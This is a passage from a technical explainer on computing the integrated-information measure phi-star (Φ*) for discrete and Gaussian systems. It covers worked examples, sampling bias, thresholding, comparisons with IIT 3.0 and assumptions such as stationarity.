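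The second property is that Φ* equals the 2008 Φ when the past has the maximum-entropy distribution. Oizumi and colleagues prove it by showing that the slope of I*(β) is zero at β = 1. There is a shorter route, which uses the lower bound. In a uniform distribution over past states the parts are independent, so p(x₀) = p(a₀) p(b₀). The decoder's probability r then splits into a factor for A and a factor for B, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

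I*(β) = I*_A(β) + I*_B(β)

Each term is the information obtained by decoding one part's past from its present, with that part's own true probabilities raised to the power β. At β = 1 these probabilities are exactly right, so the terms equal I(A₀;A₁) and I(B₀;B₁). The argument for the lower bound applies to each part separately, so neither term can be higher at any other β. The best exponent is therefore 1, and

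Φ* = I(X₀;X₁) − I(A₀;A₁) − I(B₀;B₁)

This is the 2008 Φ for the same partition, averaged over present states.

The proof uses the uniform distribution only to make the parts independent in the past, so Φ*, ΦE and ΦH are equal in any system whose parts are independent at each moment. They also share a weakness in such systems, because all three can be positive even when the parts have no effect on each other. Suppose two unconnected bits each keep their last value, except that a common disturbance flips both at once one time in ten. (Very rarely, one of them flips alone, so that all four states are equally common in the long run.) Someone who sees both bits is unsure only whether the disturbance occurred, so the whole gives about 2 − 0.469 = 1.531 bits about its past. Each bit alone gives 0.531 bits, so all three measures are about 1.531 − 2 × 0.531 = 0.469 bits.

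The third property is that Φ* is zero for identical parts. If A and B are always equal, p(a₁|a₀) and p(b₁|b₀) both equal the true probability for the whole, p(x₁|x₀), and q is its square. Setting β = ½ takes the square root, which recovers the true probability. The decoder then has the correct model, so I*(½) = I(X₀;X₁). By the lower bound, no β can give a larger value, so Φ* is zero. With n identical parts, the exponent is 1/n.

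This result depends on a single exponent being right for the whole system. Suppose each part of the duplicated-bit system also has a private bit, which flips independently with a probability of 0.1. The private bits add no interaction between the parts, so Φ* should still be zero. However, the correct exponent is ½ for the duplicated bit and 1 for the private bits, because the decoder's model of the private bits is already correct. The best single exponent is about 0.74, which gives a Φ* of about 0.10 bits. Φ* therefore corrects exactly for redundancy when the parts are only copies, but approximately when they also have other contents.

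### Reading a negative ΦE as net synergy

Mediano and colleagues agree that a negative value is awkward for an amount of integration, but they consider it reasonable if one reads ΦE as net synergy, or synergy minus redundancy. Redundancy is information that each part provides on its own, as in the duplicated bit. Synergy is information that only the parts together provide. For example, if someone tosses two coins and writes down whether they match, neither coin alone gives any information about what was written, but the two together determine it.

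Neuroscientists interpret the sign of a similar quantity in this way. *MINT*, a toolbox for analysing neural recordings, includes a Redundancy–Synergy Index, which is the information a group of neurons carries about a stimulus minus the sum of the information each neuron carries separately. A positive index indicates mostly synergy and a negative one mostly redundancy.

ΦE does not match this interpretation exactly. The index compares every neuron with the same stimulus, whereas ΦE compares each part only with that part's own past, so information that passes from one part to the other also raises ΦE. For example, when two elements copy each other's last output, each element's present state gives half of the information about the whole's past. Synergy minus redundancy is therefore zero, but ΦE equals the information of the whole.

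With this reading, a positive ΦE still shows that the whole predicts better than its parts, but a value of zero or below does not rule out integration, because redundancy can hide it. Suppose each part of the duplicated-bit system has a second bit. A's second bit is a fresh coin toss at every step, and B's second bit copies A's previous one, with an error one time in ten. This connection contributes 0.531 bits to ΦE and the duplication contributes −0.531, so ΦE is zero. Φ* is 0.531 bits, equal to the connection's contribution.

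In the same example, Φ* also detects the connection from A to B. Replacing every negative ΦE with zero would miss that connection, even though the result would satisfy both bounds, equal the 2008 Φ for a uniform past, and equal zero for identical parts. Mediano and colleagues prove that causal density, the average information transferred between pairs of parts, also satisfies the bounds.

Whether a measure needs both bounds depends on its purpose. A measure for testing IIT needs them because the theory identifies integrated information with consciousness. A negative amount of consciousness makes no sense, and it would be almost as strange for a system that retains nothing from one moment to the next to score highly, as the coin-toss system does on ΦH. For studying whether the parts of a network mostly duplicate or mostly complement each other, the sign of ΦE is useful, and Φ* does not provide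 that information.

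## How is phi-star calculated when states are discrete?

When a system has discrete states, every quantity in the definition of Φ* comes from one table of how often each past state led to each present state. The calculation has seven steps.

1. Choose a lag τ and a partition.
2. Pair each state in the recording with the state τ steps earlier, and count how often each pair occurs. A recording of 3,000 steps gives 2,999 pairs at a lag of one step.
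3. Divide the counts by the number of pairs. The cells of the table are now the joint probabilities p(x₀,x₁), the row totals are p(x₀) and the column totals are p(x₁).
4. Build a smaller table for each part by adding together the cells that differ only in the states of the other parts. Dividing each row by its total gives p(a₁|a₀) for part A, and likewise for the rest.
5. Calculate the information of the whole from the large table: I = Σ p(x₀,x₁) log₂ [p(x₀,x₁) / p(x₀)p(x₁)].
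6. Multiply the parts' conditional probabilities to get q(x₁|x₀). This covers every combination of an observed past state with an observed present state, including combinations that never occurred together.
7. Find the β that gives the highest I*(β), and subtract that value from I.

To try another partition, the investigator repeats steps 4, 6 and 7, because I stays the same.

Oizumi and colleagues use gradient ascent for the search in step 7, starting from some value of β and repeatedly adjusting it to increase the quantity being maximized. At the maximum, the average of log q over the pairs that occurred equals the average expected under the decoder's probabilities. If the expected average is higher, the decoder is overconfident and β must be lowered.

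### Three systems with two elements

Suppose two elements copy each other's last output, and each makes an independent error one time in ten. All four states are equally common in the long run. Out of 400 pairs, the expected counts at a lag of one step are:

| Past state (A, B) | Present 00 | Present 01 | Present 10 | Present 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 01 | 9 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
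| 10 | 9 | 81 | 1 | 9 |
| 11 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |

Each row contains one transition without errors (81), two with a single error (9 each) and one with two errors (1). Every present state has a probability of 0.25, so the information of the whole is

I = 0.81 log₂ (0.81/0.25) + 0.18 log₂ (0.09/0.25) + 0.01 log₂ (0.01/0.25) = 1.374 − 0.265 − 0.046 = 1.062 bits

up to rounding. For A's own table, the four cells in which A was 0 and is still 0 add up to 81 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 100. The other three combinations also come to 100. A's present state therefore gives no information about A's past, and the same holds for B. Both conditional probabilities are ½ everywhere, so q is ¼ for every pair and the decoder has nothing to work with. I*(β) is 0 at every β, and Φ* is 1.062 − 0 = 1.062 bits, the highest value the bounds allow.

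Now let each element copy only itself, with the same error rate. The table contains the same numbers, but the columns for 01 and 10 change places. I is still 1.062 bits, because exchanging columns does not affect it. A's own table changes completely: A keeps its value in 180 of the 200 cases that start from each value, so p(a₁|a₀) is 0.9 for staying the same and 0.1 for flipping. The product q then equals the true probability in every cell, such as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for 00 followed by 00. The formula for I* becomes

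I*(β) = 2 [1 − log₂ (0.9^β + 0.1^β) − 0.469β]

The mismatched-decoding information is 0.853 bits at β = ½, 1.062 at β = 1 and 0.697 at β = 2. It peaks at β = 1, where the decoder is exactly right, so Φ*, the mutual information minus this maximum, is 1.062 − 1.062 = 0 bits.

In a one-way system, A is a fresh coin toss at every step and B copies A's previous toss without error. Each past state leads to two equally likely present states, because B's next value is certain and A's is not. The present state identifies A's previous toss but carries no information about B's previous value, so I is 1 bit. Neither element carries information about its own past, so q is again ¼ everywhere and I* is 0. Φ* is therefore 1 bit, even though B never influences A. At a lag of two steps, Φ* is 0 because no information about the earlier toss remains.

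In all three systems the elements are independent at any one moment, so ΦE would give the same values as Φ*. A small change to the one-way system makes the two measures differ. Suppose A keeps its last value nine times in ten, while B still copies A perfectly. I is still 1 bit, because B's present state is A's past state. But A's present state now carries 0.531 bits about its own past, and so does B's, because B repeats A's values one step late. ΦE is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.531 = −0.062 bits. For Φ*, the highest I*(β) is 0.679 bits, at a β of about 0.69, so Φ* is 0.321 bits. The connection is as reliable as before, but cutting it loses less information, because A's own memory supplies much of the same information.

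### How the table grows

A system of n binary elements has 2ⁿ states and 4ⁿ past–present pairs. A table of these pairs has about a million cells for ten elements, or about 8 megabytes at 8 bytes per cell. For twenty elements, it has about 1.1 trillion cells, or nearly 9 terabytes.

A program can leave out states that never occurred. A recording of 3,000 steps contains at most 3,000 different states, and so at most nine million combinations of past and present, however many elements there are. The more serious shortage is of data. With too few samples, chance patterns in the counts look like information, and mutual information comes out too high on average. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives the size of the error for a past with r states, a present with s states and N independent samples:

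bias ≈ (r − 1)(s − 1) / 2N nats

For n binary elements that use all their states, r and s are both 2ⁿ. The last column below applies the formula to a recording with one sample per millisecond.

| Binary elements | States | Past–present pairs | Recording needed to bring the bias of I down to 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 0.65 seconds |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 69 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 21 hours |
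| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion | 2,500 years |

These figures are rough. Successive samples from a brain are not independent, which usually increases the amount of data needed, but a system that uses only some of its states needs less.

Subtracting the parts' information does not cancel the bias, because the parts have much smaller tables and therefore less bias. For example, a system of five elements that behave as independent coin tosses can be cut into a group of two and a group of three. With 3,000 samples, the whole appears to have 0.23 bits of information about its past, and the two parts together appear to have about 0.01 bits. Φ* would be roughly 0.22 bits, even though the system integrates no information.

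With still fewer samples per state, the error in Φ* can change direction. Suppose a recording of sixty elements is so short that neither half of thirty ever repeats a state. Each present state then has exactly one recorded past, so the estimate of I reaches its ceiling, log₂ 2,999 = 11.55 bits. But each half on its own also identifies the past perfectly. I* is 11.55 bits too, and Φ* is zero whatever the elements are really doing. (ΦE would be −11.55 bits.)

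### Corrections and shuffled controls

The simplest correction subtracts the expected bias, and Bâ shows that this does not make the estimate more variable. The correction works when samples are fairly plentiful. But for ten elements and 3,000 samples, the formula gives a bias of about 250 bits, which cannot be right because the system can hold only 10 bits.

More elaborate corrections also fail when most states occur only once. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) examines this problem in artificial neural networks, treating the pattern of active and inactive units as a discrete state. When nearly every pattern was unique, the estimated information about the correct label approached its maximum whether or not the network had learned anything about the labels, and four standard corrections did not fix this. The study therefore reports the number of distinct patterns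 divided by the number of samples. A Φ* study could report the same ratio, since a value near 1 means the estimate is worthless.

*Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) presents a method for cases where one variable has many states and the other only a few. This does not help calculate phi-star, because a system's past and present have the same set of possible states.

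Correcting the bias in Φ* is also difficult because Bâ's formula applies to mutual information, which I* is not. Subtracting the bias from I alone would overcorrect and could push Φ* below zero.

A shuffled control avoids this, because one can run the whole calculation on the shuffled data. Neuroscientists routinely use such controls when measuring information about stimuli and brain rhythms. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* shuffled the pairing of bursts and rhythms 100 times, took the average shuffled information as the bias, and counted a cell as informative only if its real value exceeded the highest of the 100. According to *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, subtracting the shuffled average slightly underestimates information when there is a lot of it, and matters most when there is little.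 Another option is quadratic extrapolation, in which one recalculates the information from fractions of the data and extends the trend to an unlimited sample. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* combines this with shuffling.

Scrambling the order of the present states relative to the past ones removes all information across time. This makes it a control for I but a poor one for integration, since the self-copying elements above have plenty of information across time and integrate none of it. A better control for Φ* is to shift one part's recording by a long, random interval relative to the other's. This preserves each part's own history but removes the relation between them, so any Φ* that remains comes mostly from sampling error.

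### Turning continuous activity into zeros and ones

To use the discrete method on voltages or other continuous signals, an investigator has to divide each signal's range into levels. The usual choice is one threshold per element, often the element's median, with values above it coded as 1 and values below it as 0.

Thresholding keeps the timing of high and low activity and does not assume that the data are Gaussian. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the values, such as a change of units, leaves the result the same. Completely independent parts stay independent, so thresholding cannot make them look integrated.

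Reducing a continuous signal to high and low states discards all other information about its size. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.5 share 0.208 bits. After each is split at its median, they agree two times out of three and share only 0.082 bits. Splitting at zero also hides the squared relation that ΦAR misses, because it keeps only an element's sign, while the element's square depends only on its magnitude.

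Thresholding never raises I, but it can raise or lower Φ*, because Φ* is a difference. Suppose a coin is tossed at each step, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Element A's level, from 0 to 3, is twice the current toss plus the previous one. Element B equals the previous toss. That toss can be worked out from A's level, so B adds no information and Φ* is 0. A threshold between levels 1 and 2 leaves only the current toss in A. This gives the one-way system described earlier, whose Φ* is 1 bit.

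In *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements*, Gomez, Mayner and colleagues (2020) replaced elements that had several levels with groups of binary elements. This changed IIT's own Φ from zero to positive in some systems and from positive to zero in others. Describing states in more detail did not always raise Φ. In a model of three neurons that occasionally fired twice instead of once, Φ was lower when the researchers treated single and double firing as different states than when they recorded only whether a neuron fired.

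Using more levels preserves more of the signal but makes the sampling problem worse. Ten elements with four levels each have as many states as twenty binary elements. *An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision* reports that estimated information kept rising with finer divisions of the data, even with an estimator that handles sparse data better than simple counting does. An investigator who picks the number of levels that gives the highest Φ* may therefore select the most biased estimate.

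### A test on binary networks

Mediano and colleagues tested Φ* only on continuous Gaussian systems and called for tests on discrete ones. Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) did such a test a few months later in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*. They generated random networks of three to six binary elements with excitatory or inhibitory connections, in which an element fires if its total input reaches a threshold. They compared Φ* with the Φ of IIT 3.0, the version of the theory current at the time, which can be calculated exactly for networks this small. They calculated Φ* with the discrete formulas in the *Practical PHI Toolbox*, a set of MATLAB programs by Kitazono and Oizumi, and checked every bipartition.

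These networks had no noise, so each would quickly have settled into a fixed state or a repeating cycle and left most of its states unvisited. Nilsen and colleagues therefore started each network from every possible state and joined the runs into one long recording. As a result, how often each state appears depends partly on the procedure. Their results also depended on the length of the recordings, probably because a longer run spends more of its time in the final state or cycle.

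Across 1,981 networks, Φ* had a rank correlation of 0.816 with the highest Φ that each network reached in any state. Many networks had a Φ of exactly 0, typically because influence ran in only one direction, or exactly 1, typically because they formed a simple loop. Without those two groups, the correlation fell to 0.698, so part of the agreement came from the difference between unintegrated networks and loops.

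One cluster of networks had a high Φ* and a low Φ. The one-way system, in which B never influences A, suggests how this can happen. IIT 3.0 calculates Φ by cutting connections in one direction at a time and using the cut that makes the least difference. Cutting the path from B to A changes nothing, so Φ is zero. The decoder for Φ* leaves out influence in both directions at once, so it loses the full bit that passes from A to B. Nilsen and colleagues offered this difference between the cuts as a partial explanation for why Φ* and similar measures overestimate Φ. In their networks, a low Φ* usually went with a low Φ, but a high Φ* went with a wide range of Φ values. They judged Φ* useful for comparing groups of networks but unreliable for any single network.

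## How is phi-star calculated when states are continuous?

Continuous signals such as voltages almost never repeat exactly, so there are no recurring states to count. An investigator can either reduce the signals to a few levels or assume a shape for their distribution. If the distribution is assumed to be Gaussian, Φ* depends only on the covariance matrix C and the lagged covariance matrix L, the same two matrices that Barrett and Seth use for ΦE.

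### Why mutual information survives when entropy does not

Suppose a voltage has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 millivolt, and an investigator sorts its values into bins 0.1 millivolts wide. The entropy of the bin numbers is about 3.72 nats. Bins ten times narrower raise it by ln 10, or 2.30 nats, to 6.02. Each further tenfold narrowing adds another 2.30 nats, and the entropy grows without limit because an exact value has infinitely many digits.

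Replacing the sum in the entropy formula with an integral leaves out the part that depends on the width of the bins. The resulting entropy is finite but depends on the units. For this voltage it is 1.42 nats in millivolts and −5.49 nats in volts, and a negative amount of uncertainty is hard to interpret.

If a second Gaussian voltage has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, knowing the second reduces the standard deviation of the first from 1 to 0.87 millivolts, which lowers its entropy by 0.144 nats. This reduction is the mutual information between the two voltages. Changing the unit or the bin width doesn't affect it, provided the bins are narrow, because the change shifts the entropy before and after by the same amount.

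Mutual information can still be infinite for continuous variables. If one element copied another without noise, its state would specify every digit of the other's state. This is another reason the method needs a noisy system.

Φ* is equally safe. A change of unit multiplies the decoder's probabilities q by a constant, which enters both terms of I*(β) with opposite signs and cancels. Mediano and colleagues prove this for Gaussian systems. It also holds without the Gaussian assumption, and for any reversible change to the values within a part, even a nonlinear one. (They list ΦH as sensitive to rescaling, but for a fixed partition it is not. Rescaling an element adds the same amount to the entropy of the whole as to the entropy of the part that contains it.)

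### Deriving the Gaussian formula

Barrett and Seth's method gives the information of the whole, so I* is the only new quantity to calculate. Calculating it requires a Gaussian version of the decoder's model, which treats the parts as independent.

Take C and L and set every entry that links two different parts to zero. The results, C_D and L_D, are block-diagonal, which means that their only nonzero entries lie in square blocks along the diagonal, one for each part. They give the best linear prediction of each part's present from its own past, and the covariance of the errors in that prediction:

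F = L_Dᵀ C_D⁻¹

S = C_D − F L_D

For Gaussian data, q(x₁|x₀) is then Gaussian with mean F x₀ and covariance S. Raising it to the power β is equivalent to dividing S by β, apart from a constant that cancels later. An exponent of ½ therefore doubles the noise variance assumed in decoding, which makes the decoder's estimates less certain.

The first term of I*(β) contains an average of q^β over all past states. The past is Gaussian too, and averaging one Gaussian over another gives a third, with covariance

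V = F C Fᵀ + S/β

V is the spread of present states that the decoder would expect. F C Fᵀ is the spread carried over from the past, and S/β is the assumed noise. Taking the logarithm and averaging over the present states that actually occur gives ½ ln [det V / det (S/β)] + ½ tr(V⁻¹C), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The second term of I*(β) is the average of ln q^β. Apart from the constant, it is −β/2 times the average squared prediction error, with each error measured relative to S. That average is exactly n, the number of elements, because S is the covariance of those very errors. The complete formula is

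I*(β) = ½ ln [det V / det (S/β)] + ½ tr(V⁻¹C) − βn/2

If the parts are independent, V equals C at β = 1. The last two terms then cancel, leaving the information of the whole, so Φ* is zero. Oizumi and colleagues give a longer form of the formula with two auxiliary matrices, which standard matrix identities reduce to this one.

### What the formula saves

The Gaussian calculation replaces the sums over pairs of states with determinants and inverses of n × n matrices, which take time roughly proportional to n³ to compute. Oizumi and colleagues applied it to 64 channels from a monkey's cortex. Sixty-four binary elements would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, while 64³ is 262,144. Tegmark makes a similar comparison for his Gaussian measures, which need a matrix whose size grows as 2b instead of 2^b for b variables.

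The Gaussian calculation also needs much less data, which is just as important. Its bias is n²/2N nats, because n² covariances link past and present. At one sample per millisecond, reducing the bias to 0.01 bits takes about 7 seconds of recording for ten elements and 29 seconds for twenty, compared with 21 hours and 2,500 years for binary elements. All these figures assume independent samples.

The remaining bias still matters when recordings are short. *phi demo*, an example script in a copy of the *Practical PHI Toolbox*, carries a warning that covariance estimates become very unstable when there are many elements and few samples. The script itself plays safe and simulates 100,000 time points for two elements. (For anyone who wants to check an installation, the exact covariances of its system give an I of 0.172 nats and a Φ* of 0.116 nats.)

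Some experiments must estimate covariances from few samples. *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography* used windows of 200 milliseconds, as a compromise between precise timing and reliable estimates. At 1,000 samples per second, each window holds 200 samples. Four channels of independent noise, each treated as its own part, would then have an average estimated Φ* of about 0.03 nats instead of zero, even if successive samples were independent. Oizumi and colleagues, who did not need to follow rapid changes, averaged the covariance matrices from 2-second windows over 600 seconds.

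If some channels exactly duplicate others, the covariance matrix has a determinant of zero and no inverse, so the investigator has to remove the redundant channels before applying the formula.

### Two elements that feed each other

Oizumi and colleagues illustrated the measures with a linear model of two elements. Each element's next value is 0.4 times the sum of both current values, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The two noise terms have correlation c.

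When c is 0, the Lyapunov equation gives each element a variance of 17/9 and the pair a covariance of 8/9. Every entry of L is 10/9. Each element is its own part, so the decoder predicts an element's present as 10/17, or 0.588, times its past, with an error variance of 21/17, or 1.235. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

I*(β) = ½ ln (1 + 0.778β) + ½ ln (1 + 0.280β) + 1.124β/(1 + 0.778β) + 0.405β/(1 + 0.280β) − β

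This is 0.312 nats at β = ½ and 0.360 at β = 1, and it peaks at 0.364 when β = 0.88. The information of the whole is 0.511 nats, so Φ* is 0.511 − 0.364 = 0.147 nats.

The table gives the exact results for this case and five others, in nats. The first row is the system with connections of 0.25 for which ΦE was 0.059.

| Connection strength | Noise correlation c | I | ΦE | ΦH | Φ* | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
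| 0.25 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.059 | 0.069 | 0.060 | 0.98 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.086 | 0.211 | 0.147 | 0.88 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.511 | −0.027 | 0.208 | 0.092 | 0.81 |
| 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.511 | −0.144 | 0.241 | 0.051 | 0.74 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.511 | −0.385 | 0.571 | 0.005 | 0.59 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 1.614 | −0.580 | 0.380 | 0.219 | 0.79 |

The information of the whole does not depend on c. The current state affects the next one only through the sum of the elements, and the next sum is 0.8 times the current sum plus noise. Correlation between the elements' noise makes the noise in the sum larger, but it makes the sum larger in the same proportion, so the past is as easy to infer as before.

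The value of c affects how much information each element provides on its own. When c is close to 1, the two elements are nearly equal, so either one provides almost as much information about the sum as both together. Ignoring the connection between them therefore loses very little information, and Φ* approaches zero. The best β approaches ½, the exponent for two identical parts.

ΦE becomes negative once c passes about 0.15. ΦH exceeds the information of the whole at c = 0.8. The exact values of ΦH dip slightly, to 0.206 at c = 0.1, before rising, although Oizumi and colleagues and Mediano and colleagues both describe ΦH as rising steadily with c.

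The last row shows that ΦE can also fail when the noise is independent. Its connections of 0.49 are close to the limit of 0.5, beyond which activity in this system grows without bound. The elements become so strongly correlated (0.92) that ΦE falls to −0.580, even though the connections are stronger than in any other row. Φ* rises with connection strength, from 0.060 to 0.147 to 0.219. When connections are weak and the noise is independent, it hardly matters which of the two measures is used.

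### Was the published formula wrong?

Mediano and colleagues rederived the Gaussian formula, got a different expression, and checked it against numerical integration. In the journal version of their comparison, they say that the formula printed by Oizumi and colleagues is incorrect, but that the original simulations match their own results.

Both versions are correct, because they are the same function of β. Where Oizumi and colleagues have −βn/2, Mediano and colleagues leave the average squared prediction error written out as three traces:

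tr(S⁻¹C) + tr(FᵀS⁻¹F C) − 2 tr(S⁻¹F L)

Because F and S are block-diagonal, every entry of C and L that links different parts drops out of these traces. The remaining entries are those used to calculate F and S, so the sum reduces to tr(S⁻¹S) = n. In the two-element model with c = 0.4, the sum is 3.85 + 1.85 − 3.70 = 2.00. The preprint by Mediano and colleagues contains every step needed to see this but does not include the simplification. Their correction therefore changes no value of Φ*, and results that other researchers obtained with the original formula do not need revising because of it.

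Oizumi and colleagues incorrectly describe the condition for the best β, a slope of zero, as a quadratic equation that can be solved without a numerical search. V⁻¹ also depends on β, which raises the degree of the equation. For the two-element model, clearing the fractions gives an equation of the fourth degree. For n elements, the degree can be as high as 2n, or 128 for their 64 channels, and no general formula solves equations above the fourth degree.

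This matters little in practice, because I*(β) has a single peak that a simple search will find. The search also takes little computation, since after one matrix decomposition per partition, trying another β takes only a few operations per element.

### Data that are not Gaussian

Mediano and colleagues recommend nearest-neighbour methods for ΦE and ΦH when continuous data have some other distribution. These methods estimate information from the distances between data points, without assuming a shape for the distribution. For Φ*, they list the general calculation as unknown as of the end of 2018. Nearest-neighbour methods estimate entropies and mutual informations, but I* is not a combination of these. Calculating it requires the decoder's probabilities themselves, raised to a power and averaged over past states.

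Other measures have a similar difficulty. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018) note in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* that ΦH and a related measure, geometric integrated information, can in principle be computed for any distribution. But the calculation runs over all possible states, which makes it very hard in large systems, so they too used Gaussian models.

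There may be a tractable way to estimate Φ* for continuous states, at least when every element is its own part. The decoder then needs only the joint distribution of each element's present and past states, which is two-dimensional and can be estimated fairly well from a few thousand samples. The past states to average over come from the recording, and a nearest-neighbour method could estimate I. But errors in the two estimates might not cancel, so the difference could fall outside the bounds. Such an estimator would need testing on systems with a known Φ*.

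When the data are not Gaussian, the easiest option is still to apply the Gaussian formula. The result is the exact Φ* of a Gaussian system with the same covariances as the data. It therefore lies between zero and the information of that Gaussian system, but it can exceed the information of the real system.

For the pair of binary elements that copy each other with one error in ten, the exact Φ* is 1.062 bits. Each element has a correlation of 0.8 with the other's past, for which the Gaussian formula gives 1.474 bits, 39% too high. As errors become rarer, the exact value approaches 2 bits while the Gaussian value grows without limit. Although nobody would choose the Gaussian formula for binary data, it would produce much the same error for a voltage that jumps between two levels.

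Reversible changes within a part do not affect the true Φ*, so an investigator can partly correct for non-Gaussian data by replacing each channel's values with Gaussian values of the same rank. This removes skew and long tails from each channel before the investigator calculates the covariances. However, the relations between channels, which Φ* measures, can still be non-Gaussian.

### What the formula misses in nonlinear systems

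A relation between elements can be strong without affecting their covariances. Suppose A and B each take a new random value at every step, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A third element, C, equals the product of their previous values plus its own noise, which also has a variance of 1.

When A is high, C is as likely to be high as low, depending on the sign of B. The covariance between A's past and C's present is therefore zero, and the same holds for B. Nothing else carries over from one step to the next, so every entry of L is zero. The Gaussian formula gives I = 0 and Φ* = 0 for every partition.

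The system carries at least 0.27 nats of information about its past. Given A's previous value, C is a noisy, rescaled copy of B's previous value, and it provides 0.27 nats about B when averaged over the values of A. A linear copy of B with the same noise would provide 0.35 nats. None of the three elements carries information about its own past, so when each element is its own part, Φ* equals the information in the whole system. Φ* is therefore at least 0.27 nats, or 0.38 bits, whereas the formula gives zero.

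The discrete method does better in this example. If each element's code is 1 above zero and 0 below, C's code indicates with about 69% accuracy whether the codes of A and B matched. Φ* for the coded system is 0.10 bits, which is only about a quarter of the lower bound for the true value but enough to reveal the connection in a long recording.

The Gaussian formula can detect part of a multiplicative connection if the inputs vary around a level other than zero. If A and B both have a mean of 1, two-thirds of the variance in their product comes from terms that are linear in A or B, which appear in the covariances. Firing rates vary around a positive mean because they cannot be negative. Voltages filtered to remove slow drifts vary around zero, so the formula could fail to detect a purely multiplicative interaction between them. A low Gaussian Φ* is therefore weak evidence that a nonlinear system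 integrates little information.

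## What does phi-star assume about a system's dynamics?

The calculation of Φ* treats a recording as thousands of samples of one unchanging process, whether it uses counts or covariances. It also compares only two moments, needs the system to visit more than one state, and leaves out anything unrecorded. Real systems break each of these conditions to some degree.

### Stationarity

For Φ*, a system is stationary if the probabilities of its states and of its transitions over the chosen lag stay constant. Φ* then has one value for the whole period. Mediano and colleagues also assume that the system is ergodic, meaning that a single long recording contains the states in their true proportions.

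Drift in firing rates can make unconnected elements look integrated. Suppose two such elements fire at random, each in 10% of time steps during the first half of a recording and in 90% during the second half. Within either half, the past gives no information about the present, so Φ* is zero. Over the whole recording, if both elements fired in the past state, that state probably came from the second half, so both are likely to fire in the present state too. The present state therefore appears to carry 0.56 bits of information about the past, and Φ* is 0.09 bits. If only one element's firing rate drifted, Φ* would stay at zero, because the two elements would still be independent.

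Learning can have the opposite effect, lowering Φ* for the recording as a whole. Suppose two elements behave as independent coin tosses for the first half of the recording and then learn to copy each other with one error in ten. Φ* is 0 in the first half and 1.062 bits in the second. For the whole recording it is 0.263 bits, about half the average of the two.

A simple test for stationarity is to cut the recording into pieces and see whether their covariances or counts differ by more than chance. For a linear autoregressive model, Mediano and colleagues use an exact condition, that the largest absolute eigenvalue of the connection matrix W must be below 1. If this value is close to 1 in a fitted model, fluctuations die away so slowly that they are indistinguishable from drift in a short recording.

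Barrett and Seth suggest three remedies: removing slow trends, replacing each value with its change since the last one (first differences), and cutting the recording into short windows. All three have drawbacks. Removing trends also removes any integration that happens slowly. Taking first differences can create integration that the system lacks. Suppose two unconnected elements receive fresh Gaussian noise at every step, and the noise has a correlation of 0.8 between the elements. Nothing carries over from one step to the next, so Φ* is zero. But each difference shares a value with the one before it, so the differenced recording carries information about its own past. Because the noise is correlated between the elements, the decoder recovers only part of that information, and Φ* rises to 0.108 nats.

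Short windows contain fewer samples, which increases the sampling bias. Mediano and colleagues point out that the statistics are unlikely to stay constant over a long segment, but in a short one the system may not visit all the states it eventually would. Oizumi and colleagues averaged the covariances of short windows, which reduced the effect of slow drifts in the average voltage, provided that each window had its own mean subtracted. They still had to assume that the covariances stayed constant for ten minutes.

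Another option is to sort brain activity into metastable states, patterns that last for a while before changing, and calculate one value for each. This requires a way to find where one state ends and the next begins.

No test can rule out a later change in a system's statistics. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, point out that such a change could happen the moment a recording stops, so an investigator never knows whether they have seen everything the system can do. They consider this a reason not to base a fundamental measure of consciousness on the empirical distribution. It is less of a problem when Φ* is used to describe the recorded period.

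### Memory and the choice of lag

Few real systems are Markovian. According to Barrett and Mediano, brain dynamics depend on their history at many levels, from single ion-channel currents to the EEG. Coarse observation can also create this kind of memory. In their example, a random walker moves one step up or down at each tick, so its next position depends only on its current one. An observer records only whether the walker is above a threshold. A walker that has just crossed the threshold must be near it and could easily cross back, while one that crossed long ago may be far away. The observer's next reading therefore depends on earlier readings as well as the present one.

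Unlike the Φ of IIT, Φ* is defined for a stationary system with memory. But it doesn't capture anything that depends on more than the two points in time it compares.

Suppose A is a fresh coin toss at every step, and B fires if A's last two tosses differed. A's history determines B completely, but either toss alone gives no information about B, so I and Φ* are zero at every lag. If the investigator redefines the past state as the last two states together, I is 1 bit. Neither element predicts itself, so Φ* is also 1 bit. For ten binary elements, this change makes the table of counts 1,024 times larger. Barrett and Seth suggested a similar extension of ΦE, from one past state to the whole past trajectory. To decide whether to include earlier states, an investigator can check whether adding them to a model improves its predictions on new data.

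Even when a single lag is enough, the choice of lag matters. Oizumi and colleagues varied it from 1 to 500 milliseconds in their recordings from an awake monkey. The information of the whole fell steadily as the lag increased, but Φ* peaked at about 20 milliseconds. Φ* was probably lower at 1 millisecond because a voltage barely changes in that time, so each channel's past predicts its present well and the decoder loses little information by ignoring the other channels.

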